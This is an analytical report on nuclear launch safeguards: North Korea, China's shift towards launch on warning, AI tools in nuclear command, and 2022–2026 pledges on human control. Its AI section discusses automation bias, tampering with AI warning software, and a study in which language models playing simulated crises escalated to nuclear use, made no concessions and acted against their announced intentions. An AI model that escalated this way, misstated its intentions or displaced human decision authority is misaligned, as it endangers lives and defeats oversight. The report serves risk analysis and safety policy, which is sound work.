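Smaller gestures have achieved little so far. President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea has removed propaganda loudspeakers and pulled soldiers back from guard posts. President Trump cut some joint drills with South Korea from the summer of 2026, but the two armies held them in October, according to Jooheon Kim's *ROK kicks off exercise on countering North Korea, postponed drills with US* (2026). In November a North Korean official called another allied exercise a rehearsal for nuclear war and promised a stronger deterrent, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea says US-South Korea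 nuclear drill shows need for stronger nuclear* (2026). These gestures are a poor test of restraint, because the allies only postponed the summer drills and none of the gestures affected the plans to strike Kim Jong Un.

Foreign restraint would not remove Kim's domestic fears. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* argues that under the 2022 law, North Korea might use nuclear weapons to save the regime even in a crisis with internal causes. Fear of rivals at home also gives Kim a reason to keep the launch decision to himself. If he felt safer from foreign attack, he could do so without arranging for anyone to act after his death. That would reduce the risk of a launch by a confused officer, but it would not stop Kim from giving a reckless order.

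## China's move from stored warheads towards launch on warning

China, like North Korea, leaves the launch decision to its top leadership, but for most of its nuclear history it planned to retaliate slowly, after absorbing an attack, and stored its warheads apart from its missiles. Over the past decade it has built silos, radars and satellites that could let it launch before the first enemy warhead explodes. It has probably not given up the delay before retaliation yet, though outsiders cannot see whether its missiles carry warheads.

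### Warheads kept in the mountains

Only the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that runs the armed forces under Xi Jinping, can order a nuclear launch. Missile crews normally have no warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, nearly all of them stored at regional depots or at a hardened central site in the Qinling mountains.

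Analysts describe six stages from ordinary readiness to launch. After the everyday stage, missile bases speed up their preparations and then go to maximum readiness. Next, designated base commanders gain authority to fire as soon as a formal order arrives. A preparatory order then sets the timing and sends mobile launchers to their sites, and the commission's formal order completes the sequence. At some point, special units must bring the warheads out of storage so that crews can mount them. According to a seminar notice from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, this delays a launch by hours, or possibly days.

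A state with this arrangement can hardly launch on a false alarm, because the delay is longer than an incoming missile's flight. Supporters of de-alerting wanted the same kind of delay for the United States and Russia, and China had it without a treaty. China could accept this delay because it hid mobile launchers in tunnels across large mountain areas. Kristensen and colleagues think that even a large nuclear power could not destroy all of them.

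Storage also keeps the warheads out of the hands of missile commanders. A rebellious commander would need accomplices at a depot that answers to the Central Military Commission. American presidents relied on codes for this purpose, but Strategic Air Command left the codes with its Minuteman crews. China's physical separation is harder to bypass in that way. It is incomplete, though, because the Rocket Force runs both the missiles and the base that oversees the central stockpile.

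Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has also promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Storing warheads fits this promise but does not guarantee it, since a state planning a first strike could take its time mounting them. Chinese officials have said privately that China might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) describes a 2004 military text that upholds the promise but suggests making nuclear threats in response to conventional attacks on nuclear sites or major cities.

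### Silos, sensors and submarines

The Pentagon calls the capability China is building "early warning counterstrike", a phrase from Chinese military writing. Its 2025 report on China's armed forces likens this to launch on warning. The report came out on 23 December, according to *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025). The Pentagon judged that China "probably made progress" towards the capability in 2024, as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*.

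| Date | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A military textbook describes a counter-attack after the enemy launches but before its warheads explode | Published text, not official policy |
| 2015 | A defence white paper sets the aim of better early warning | Official statement |
| From March 2020 | China builds 320 silos in three desert fields | Visible in satellite images |
| November 2021 | A missile unit, told in a drill that it will be hit in five minutes, launches on the spot | Chinese report that does not state whether the unit was nuclear |
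| 2024 | About 24 warheads are mounted on missiles | Estimate by a Swedish research institute, SIPRI |
| December 2024 | China fires several long-range missiles in rapid succession | Pentagon report |
| Early 2025 | China has five early-warning satellites | Pentagon assessment ("likely") |
| December 2025 | More than 100 of the new silos hold missiles | Pentagon assessment ("likely"), not corroborated |

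The silos are the firmest evidence, since anyone can buy satellite images of them. Their contents are much less certain. The Federation of American Scientists, where Kristensen's team works, has not been able to corroborate the Pentagon's claim about loaded silos from commercial images, though the Pentagon may have other intelligence. Kristensen's team can reproduce the Pentagon's total of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos. That suggests China has made warheads for its new silo-based missiles, but the warheads could still be in a depot.

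The growth of the arsenal has also slowed, at least for now. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) quotes the Pentagon's finding that the stockpile stayed in the "low 600s" through 2024. The Pentagon still expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Independent estimates also rose little, from about 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) to 620 a year later.

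China's warning system appears to be fast. Its satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes, according to Pentagon figures in The Washington Times (2025). That is close to the American timetable, in which warning teams report at minute 4. No comparable public timetable covers what China does after the alert, but Cheng cites Kristensen's estimate that the leadership would have only a couple of minutes to deliberate.

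None of this proves that China has changed its practice. Kristensen and colleagues note that a state might rehearse quick launches so that it could disperse and fire its missiles in a crisis, without planning to launch on warning. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, find that China has the sensors, ready missiles and command links for a basic version of launch on warning but does not appear to have adopted it. Cheng thinks China is probably adopting it. Both can be right, because a state can spend years installing a system before relying on it.

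A submarine at sea cannot collect warheads from storage in a mountain, so it has to carry them if it is to retaliate. That would end both the delay and the commission's physical custody for those weapons. The Pentagon reported "near-continuous" patrols from 2021, and some US officials have told Kristensen's team that the submarines carry warheads, but nobody has confirmed that they do. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six submarines in port or at a shipyard.

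Even if armed, China's submarines would not give it the security that American submarines give the United States. They are noisier than American and Russian submarines, and their longest-range missile cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea. China therefore still depends mainly on its land-based missiles, of which those in silos are the easiest for an enemy to find.

China could also adopt launch on warning only in a crisis. At Yumen and Hami, two of the three silo fields, it has built or is digging underground facilities that could store warheads close to the missiles, so crews could mount them when tension rose. This would keep the delay in normal times but remove it in a crisis, when officers are most likely to believe a false alarm. It could also set off the re-alerting race that critics of de-alerting fear.

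### Checking the warning

Once the warheads are on the missiles, protection against a false alarm depends on how carefully officers check the warning. American teams look for confirmation from both satellites and radar. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) assesses that China probably has no rule requiring this, even though it has both kinds of sensor.

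The evidence is indirect. Chinese researchers have concentrated on combining data from many sensors into a single score, often with machine learning. This can correct for noise, but it can also hide which sensor made a detection. A strong signal from one faulty satellite could push the score past the alarm threshold even if the radars had detected nothing. An officer who saw only the score would not know that the alarm rested on only one source.

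Richter and Tom also find signs that the military values speed over checks. In 2025 a Chinese defence university publication praised a Rocket Force research director for removing security measures that slowed command. An earlier review of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence found that the writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, whereas American analysts gave more weight to false alarms.

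Some Chinese experts take false alarms seriously. In 2021 a writer in the military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation, which Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to adopt. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, has warned that higher readiness among the major powers makes false alarms more likely. Richter and Tom concede that the subject is too secret for them to be highly confident. Journals on sensor design are unlikely to describe launch rules, so China may have a rule that they do not mention.

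A false alarm could also lead China to break its promise of no first use unintentionally. The 2013 textbook treats launching before the enemy's warheads explode as compatible with this promise, because the enemy has already attacked. Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at the foreign ministry, has said that launching on warning would violate it. The dispute matters most if the warning is wrong, because China would then have used nuclear weapons first while everyone in its chain of command believed it was retaliating.

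### How much depends on the United States

The most common explanation for the change is fear that American weapons could destroy China's arsenal. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), Chinese leaders have always sized their force against their main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could strike back at Soviet cities. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as that adversary. In 2019, China still had only about 290 warheads, and its missiles could have carried fewer than half of them to the American mainland.

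*Launch-On-Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* identifies American precision weapons, missile defences and surveillance as the threats that could push China to adopt launch on warning. A US Air Force institute has also concluded that American forces could strike or disrupt the mountain depots where China stores warheads, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Missile defences matter as well as precision weapons, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose China has 100 missiles able to reach the United States, a first strike would destroy 90 of them, and American defences can stop up to ten. The defences could then stop every missile that survived the strike.

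| China's choice | Missiles launched | Missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 100 missiles and wait | 10 | 0 |
| Keep 100 missiles and launch on warning | 100 | 90 |
| Build 400 missiles and wait | 40 | 30 |

US missile defences that could do little against a full Chinese attack could stop every missile that survived a US first strike. They therefore make it riskier for China to wait before launching, even though they destroy nothing on Chinese soil. If the United States limited both its defences and its ability to find and hit Chinese missiles, China would have less reason to launch early.

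China can also reduce this dependence by building more missiles. In the example, the larger force lets it get 30 missiles through without giving up the delay. Kristensen and colleagues accept that a larger arsenal might make China's leaders less anxious and less likely to overreact. But China has chosen to put missiles in silos, which add to the pressure to launch early. The new silo fields are, however, beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles.

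American restraint would have less effect on other motives. Cheng reviews arguments that China wants a great power's arsenal, or more freedom to act in a war over Taiwan. In Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted*, the analyst Tong Zhao attributes the build-up largely to a belief that China's apparent weakness invited American assertiveness. A leader who held that belief might read American restraint as proof that the build-up was working, and keep building.

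The Rocket Force has its own interest in the change. Xi made it a full service in the reforms of 2015–16, and it has since gained at least 11 missile brigades, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Dancers at the Knife's Edge*. Engineers at the force's university have published papers promoting early warning counterstrike. The force has new silos and a link to new sensors, so it has an obvious reason to want a mission that uses both, and American restraint would not remove that reason. However, there is little public evidence that such lobbying drove the decision, and Cheng notes doubts about how much expert writing influences Xi.

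Zhang's account fits the long record best, because China stopped once before when its leaders thought they had enough. It is harder to know how much would be enough against the United States, because its defences can improve and its forces will respond to the new silos. If American planners target the silos and build more weapons to hit them, they will strengthen the fear that led China to build the silos.

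### Whether a centralised state keeps its safeguards better

China kept its warheads in storage for decades while the United States and Russia kept large forces ready to fire. Party control probably helped keep them there, because the Central Military Commission has historically been reluctant to give warheads to the armed services, and no service could overrule it. In the United States, by contrast, the navy resisted coded locks for decades.

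China's leaders also do not risk losing an election if they look weak. Retired general Pan Zhenqiang has said that nationalist calls to drop the no-first-use promise are popular with the public and some officers, but the leadership kept it. China would gain little from starting a nuclear war, so the promise also suits its interests, and centralisation may not be the main reason it survives. Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* describes Chinese strategists as confident in their conventional forces in East Asia and convinced that the United States will remain stronger in nuclear weapons.

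The recent purges are the clearest link between party control and the delay. In July 2023 Xi removed the Rocket Force's commander and its political commissar, the party's representative, and replaced them with officers from the navy and air force. The defence minister lost his post that October. Kristensen and colleagues think the purges make it unlikely that Xi would hand warheads to the military in normal times. Cheng expects Xi's doubts about the military to also make him hesitate to delegate launch authority in advance.

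A safeguard that depends on Xi's distrust of his commanders could weaken, however. The Pentagon expects the purges to disrupt the force at first but thinks they may make it more effective later (Erickson 2025). If Xi comes to trust the new commanders, he will have less reason to keep the warheads from them. The corruption inquiry may also have made some missiles readier to launch already. US intelligence reported in early 2024 that some silo lids would not open properly, and the Pentagon thinks the inquiry probably led to repairs.

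The faulty lids also suggest that information can travel poorly in such a system. China had built dozens of silos before anyone fixed a defect that could have kept the missiles from launching. Officers who hide a broken lid might also hide a run of false alarms, particularly if Xi favours the new warning system. Few people may be in a position to warn him. Leveringhaus (2025) finds that China's nuclear experts have a diminishing role, and Zhao thinks many top officials know little about the country's nuclear strategy.

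One leader can also change course in secret. Zhang dates the decision on the size of the new force to the reforms of 2015–16, but outside analysts did not find the silo fields until 2021, and the government has still barely acknowledged them. Mounting the warheads would be easier to hide than digging 320 silos, and Xi could order it without a vote or public debate. American presidents can change alert levels in secret too, but Congress and the press have more ways of finding out.

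Secrecy also reduces what China gains from its caution. If the warheads are still in the mountains, American officers have less reason to fear a sudden Chinese launch. But they cannot verify that the warheads are there, so they have to plan for missiles that are ready to fire. The DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, adds to the problem. Kristensen and colleagues warn that the United States could mistake a conventional launch for a nuclear one and retaliate, or even strike first if it saw the preparations.

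Centralised power seems more likely to preserve safeguards that secure the leader's control than those that slow the leader down. Storing warheads apart from missiles did both, which is partly why the practice lasted. Launch on warning would require crews to have warheads on their missiles before an alarm came, which would remove the delay and leave Xi's control dependent on other safeguards, such as codes and loyal officers. If he decided that these secured his control as well as storage did, he would keep the warheads in storage only if he valued the delay as protection against his own mistakes.

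## AI advice inside nuclear command

China's military researchers use machine learning to combine warning data, and the United States is developing similar tools. Both governments say that a person will still decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But that person will increasingly depend on software to judge whether an attack is real and how to respond. AI could therefore bypass human authorisation even if both governments still require it.

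### What AI does in US nuclear command

Computers have helped American officers detect missiles for decades. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the AI now entering these systems as narrow, meaning that each program does one job and cannot apply what it has learned to another. Planners have preferred programs that always give the same output for the same input, because engineers can check how those programs reach their outputs.

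In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), however, reports that the department gives nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some nuclear projects continue.

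In February 2026 more than 60 specialists met to discuss the subject. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on the meeting and includes a paper on where AI could help, written by Austin Long, a former official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff. The table combines these accounts.

| Task | Use of AI | Status | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Pathfinder, a NORAD system, combines data from more than 300 sensors | In use | Mishra and Reiner |
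| Warning | Software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile | In development in 2024 | Agahi |
| Intelligence and targeting | Machine learning sorts satellite images, which planners use to choose targets | In use | Federation of American Scientists |
| Planning | AI helps draft new strike options during a crisis | Proposed | Federation of American Scientists |
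| Cyber defence | AI helps protect nuclear command networks | Work under way | Scharre and Depp |
| Maintenance | Programs predict equipment failures from past data | In use | Mishra and Reiner |

AI can also influence a nuclear decision from outside the nuclear command system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points to the use of AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, all of which could affect how leaders interpret a warning. Presidents rely on the same intelligence agencies in a nuclear crisis as in a conventional war, so they could receive a flawed AI assessment even if the warning system itself had never used AI.

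US officials promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans", and that it planned to use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decisions. Congress had already declared, in the defence act for 2025, that AI must not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. These commitments cover the final steps of a launch, but it is less clear how much of the earlier work people must do themselves, such as judging whether a warning is real.

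Much less is public about other nuclear states. Richter and Tom describe China's research on combining sensor data, but not how much of it the Rocket Force uses. The claim that AI runs part of Russia's Perimeter remains unconfirmed. Long thinks that letting AI decide on a launch could appeal to a leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate but trusts neither a successor nor the generals. Such a leader might commission an AI imitation of his own judgement to take over if he died. Kim Jong Un faces this problem, but there is no public evidence that he is considering this solution. Nobody knows how faithful such an imitation would be.

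### How AI could give leaders more time

The strongest reason to use AI for early warning is that the existing system already makes mistakes. Long points out that American early warning is highly automated, and thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk of one from the present system. According to Agahi, AI could help by comparing the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, and by looking for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor.

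In Barrett and colleagues' model, if AI cut the average time to resolve a false alarm from 3.5 minutes to 2, the share still unresolved after ten minutes would fall from about 6 to 0.7 percent. Detecting launches earlier would also help by extending the ten minutes available. The gain would be proportionally much smaller for a suspected missile from a nearby submarine. If leaders had only one minute to decide, the same cut would reduce the unresolved share from about 75 to 61 percent.

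A program trained on past launches can learn to recognise a missile but not a nuclear attack, because almost all of those launches were tests, space launches or conventional strikes. Whether a launch is a threat also depends on the political situation. Long suggests giving the program intelligence on how ready an adversary's forces are and where its submarines patrol. This would supply some of the context, but in a crisis it could also make a false alarm more convincing, because a frightened adversary may have raised its readiness only to protect itself.

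Faster analysis gives leaders more time to decide only if they use the minutes saved to think. Officers who receive an assessment sooner may expect the president to answer sooner. One speaker at the Federation's meeting argued that slowness can calm a crisis, because diplomats need time to talk. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 instead treats adopting AI as a race.

AI can also shorten the other side's decision time. If it helped the United States find mobile launchers or submarines, it could give the American president a clearer picture, but Russian, Chinese or North Korean leaders might fear losing their launchers or submarines and plan to fire earlier.

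### How the person can be bypassed

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Federation of American Scientists warns that it can turn the person who makes the final decision into someone who merely watches the AI decide. This could happen even if the rules required a human in the loop and that human pressed the button.

A simple calculation shows how this could cancel the benefit of a better machine. All the numbers are invented.

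| | Present system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| False attack warnings a year | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Share that people catch | 99% | 90% |
| False warnings that get past them each year | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The better system produces a fifth as many false warnings, but the people who trust it miss ten times as large a share of them. Twice as many therefore get through. If f is the yearly number of false warnings and c is the share that people catch, the number that get through is

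f × (1 − c).

The new system is safer only if people catch more than 95 percent of its false warnings. If their vigilance slipped from 99 to 98 percent, 0.0004 false warnings a year would get through, less than half as many as before. The system's safety therefore depends on how people react to the machine, which nobody can learn by testing the machine alone.

How officers react to a false warning is hard to measure. At a rate of 0.02 a year, one comes on average every fifty years, so most officers would never see one. To test them, commanders would have to add false warnings to drills. If crews caught all of the first 59, that would be just enough to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that they catch at least 95 percent of false warnings. This conclusion would hold for real alarms only if crews behave the same way in them as in drills.

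Operators can also trust an AI system too little, which may make them hesitate when speed matters, as Saltini and Pan (2024) note in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. Excessive distrust endangers the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, just as excessive trust endangers the "never" side.

Some errors get past people who see only the programs' conclusions. If one program mistakes a satellite for a missile and three others build on its output, the president may hear that four systems agree, which would look like independent confirmation even though all four depend on the same mistake. The rule that two different types of sensor must detect an attack protects against this only if officers can still see what each sensor detected.

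An officer may also be unable to find out why a system reached its conclusion. Large AI models are difficult to interpret even when there is plenty of time, and a president may have only a few minutes. Long describes how the "Black Book", a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, could gradually become an adviser:

- A tablet shows the same pages.
- The tablet links to other databases, so the president can look things up without asking an officer.
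- The software guesses what the president wants to know and offers it.
- The software recommends courses of action and lists their advantages and drawbacks.

Long thinks each step may be reasonable but is probably riskier than the one before. From the third step on, the software filters what the president sees, and a president in a hurry would struggle to notice what was left out.

An adversary could exploit this dependence to convince a president that an attack is under way, or that a real one is not, without taking control of any missiles. The Federation of American Scientists lists weak points including a model's training data, its code and the information it receives in use. In a large, opaque model, tampering could go unnoticed for a long time. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, has called for protecting "the integrity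 of the information underpinning operational decisions".

Combining sensor data in one program can make deception easier. To deceive both satellites and radars, an adversary would have to fool two different kinds of equipment. If officers relied only on a program that merged the data, tampering with that program might be enough. AI can help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, but a defensive tool with access to many parts of the network would itself be worth attacking.

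A human check is weakest against deliberate deception. Petrov doubted the satellites partly because an attack with five missiles made no sense, and a capable adversary would try to make false data look plausible. Against such deception, the value of the safeguard depends on whether rivals stay out of each other's warning systems. A government that discovers an intruder may not be able to tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing an attack.

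### What is known about people's trust in machines

There is little public evidence about how nuclear officers would treat AI advice. The nearest historical case is the repeat alarm of 6 June 1980, when officers acted on a warning from a system they already knew was faulty, but took only reversible precautions.

Experiments with the public suggest that people's reliance on AI advice depends on how familiar they are with AI. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Training might therefore help, but a little training could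 be worse than none. These results may not apply to warning officers, who practise their task constantly and know how serious a mistake could be.

Agahi draws a warning from the war in Iran, where American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and find targets faster. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. It is unclear how far AI contributed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites officials who blamed too much reliance on AI, but also outdated intelligence and warnings that had been ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If the intelligence was out of date, even flawless software could have passed the error on, and faster targeting would have left people less time to find it.

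### Nuclear crises played by AI models

Leaders might also ask AI how to respond to an attack or a threat. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) behaved in simulated nuclear crises. They played 21 games, each model leading one of two fictional powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

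At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic nuclear threat or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
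| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times in the games. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that simulated accidents. Under this rule, any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme, and the opponent could not tell that the change was unintended. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had described the strikes it chose as "strictly limited" to military targets.

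None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its own level of escalation only 25 percent of the time.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and won none of its matches against the other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its matches. Payne suspects that the model had learned in training to avoid escalation but that the prospect of certain defeat overrode this, though he cannot confirm it without access to the training. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

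These figures do not show how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. The models played leaders rather than advisers, and the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. In some scenarios the models were told that their opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders was described as unpredictable and willing to take risks. The game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. People playing to win under these rules might also have used nuclear weapons often, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

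According to Payne, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had earlier given language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts. But both that study and Payne's used models that their developers have since replaced, and Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to be confident of every finding.

The games are more useful as a warning about testing. A model that was cautious in one setting became aggressive in another, so testing an adviser without time pressure could give false reassurance about how it would behave when a president has minutes to decide. Reading the model's reasoning would not have solved this, because its stated reasoning was a poor guide to what it would do. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2's reasoning included the observation that opponents were exploiting its restraint, but it did not change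 course.

The models made no concessions, and an AI adviser with the same tendency might leave them off its list of options. Weiner's survey suggests that the options on a list affect what people choose, so the omission could push a president towards escalation even if the adviser never recommended a strike, unless a human adviser noticed the gap.

### A numerical ceiling on accidental launch

Requiring a person to decide does not limit how often that person will be misled. In War on the Rocks on 6 December 2024, Saltini and Pan proposed that governments limit the risk of nuclear use instead. States would first agree that AI should not increase that risk, then set a measurable target, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. Each state could choose its own technology, provided it met the target.

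Saltini and Pan suggest applying event trees, a method used in civil nuclear power, to an AI system that produces false threat data. An event tree starts from one failure and traces what could happen next. Engineers use event trees to help estimate risks such as a large release of radioactive material from a reactor. In 1986 the American regulator set a benchmark for that risk of less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year of a reactor's operation.

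Suppose the system does this once a year. Automatic checks miss 1 in 1,000 of these errors, operators miss 1 in 100 of what remains, and leaders launch in response to 1 in 10 of the warnings that reach them. The yearly rate of mistaken launches is

1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000,

which is ten times the ceiling. The state would have to take the AI off that task or improve the checks.

The multiplication is valid only if the checks fail independently. If 1 percent of the errors came from corrupted source data that neither the automatic checks nor the operators caught, those errors alone would cause 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000 launches a year, ten thousand times the ceiling. The result depends almost entirely on the share of errors that get past both checks, which engineers would find very hard to estimate.

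A state could never confirm from experience that it had met the target, because it would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate was below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. Drills would not be enough either. Take the better warning system from the earlier example, with 0.02 false warnings a year, and assume cautiously that every false warning people fail to catch leads to a launch. People could then miss no more than 1 in 200,000 false warnings, and showing that they met this limit would take about 600,000 drills without a single miss.

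The existing estimates are far too imprecise. Barrett and colleagues' median for false alarms between the United States and Russia is 90,000 times the proposed ceiling, and the top of their range is 350 times the bottom. Reactor engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, but there are far fewer relevant failures to study in nuclear command, where adversaries also look for new ways to cause them.

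Saltini and Pan accept that these methods are weak on human and organisational failures. They also accept that states might be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or might find that even the lowest risk they could reach is unacceptable. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show that promises about human control are inadequate. That is a good reason to do the analysis, but not to write the number into an agreement, because no rival could check it and a government could meet it on paper by choosing favourable assumptions.

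Their broader goal, that AI should not add to the risk, looks more practical. A government could run the same drills with and without a new tool and count how many false warnings the crews failed to catch. It would not need to know how likely a president is to launch, since that probability would be roughly the same in both cases. The comparison would still miss rare failures and some forms of sabotage, but it could have revealed the loss of vigilance in the example of the better system.

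### Tests, reviews and firebreaks

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard method for this kind of testing. Several American defence and nuclear weapons bodies, including Strategic Command, would write the method and use it to judge how often each proposed AI tool makes things up, how people work with it and how well it withstands attack. They would test each tool with operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure, as they would be in a real alarm. The specialists who met in 2026 also wanted tests of people and AI together, since models can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others.

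The method's main weakness is that Strategic Command would help test tools that it wants. Its predecessor, Strategic Air Command, had a similar conflict of interest over the Minuteman codes. The proposal would add two Pentagon bodies with AI expertise to the council that oversees nuclear weapons. This would improve the advice the council receives but would not make the testing independent.

Independent fail-safe reviews could help with that. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as comprehensive, periodic checks on whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use, and wants every nuclear state to conduct them. The United States offers an encouraging precedent. After Kirkpatrick's committee reviewed the safeguards in 1992, the navy fitted coded devices to its missile submarines, a step it had resisted for decades.

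AI is harder to review than a lock, which works the same way for years. Developers may update a model several times between reviews, and each update could change its behaviour. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that systems behave largely as designed or that engineers can test them adequately. A review every decade would therefore not be enough, and a significant update should trigger a new review. Because of secrecy, outsiders may also never learn whether a government acted on a review, as with much of Kirkpatrick's.

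The Firebreaks project is looking for more specific rules. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes it as a joint effort with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The partners plan to list policies for reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations and test them in tabletop exercises for the American system. They will then ask experts on other nuclear states whether the same policies could work there. A rule that suits a country with many submarines and several warning centres may not suit one that expects to lose its only command post.

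One such rule, which the Federation's 2026 report calls "firebreaks", is that the military should not extend a tool introduced for maintenance or logistics to warning or decision support without new tests and approval. This would guard against gradual bypass, in which AI comes to shape launch decisions through steps that each seem small, without anyone deciding that it should. The rule would also do little to slow officers in a crisis, because it restricts which tools they adopt beforehand.

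A state can adopt most of these measures alone and would benefit even if its rivals did nothing, because the measures reduce its own mistakes. They cannot stop a rival from falsifying data or trusting a poor system. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Rivals could usefully agree not to hack each other's warning and command software, but each side would find it hard to prove that it had complied and would be reluctant to reveal how it had caught the other cheating.

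## Pledges to keep humans in control, 2022 to 2026

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. This is a simpler promise than agreeing to stay out of each other's software, which they have not done. Their promises cover different parts of the launch process, and none includes a way for rivals to check it.

### From a joint paper to a summit statement

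In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI. That August, Britain, France and the United States committed themselves to human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, in a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises two other nuclear powers, Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* gives the exact wording of these and later promises.

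At a conference in The Hague in 2023, the US State Department proposed that all states adopt the language of the American pledge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. Paul Dean, a department official, later asked China and Russia to match the pledge, as Thubron reports in *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

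The Biden–Xi statement is narrower than the 2022 paper because it leaves out "informing" and "executing". A state could honour it while software assessed the warning, wrote the president's options and transmitted the order. The statement also doesn't specify when the person must decide, so a government that adopted Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode could claim that a human had made the decision in advance. That claim would be harder to reconcile with the 2022 paper, since no person would be involved in executing the decision.

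| Statement | What people are to control | Does it reach warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Every action critical to informing or executing a decision on nuclear use | Probably, through "informing" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act for 2025 | The execution of the president's nuclear decisions | No |
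| China's arms control white paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems", with people ultimately responsible | Unclear |
| India, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
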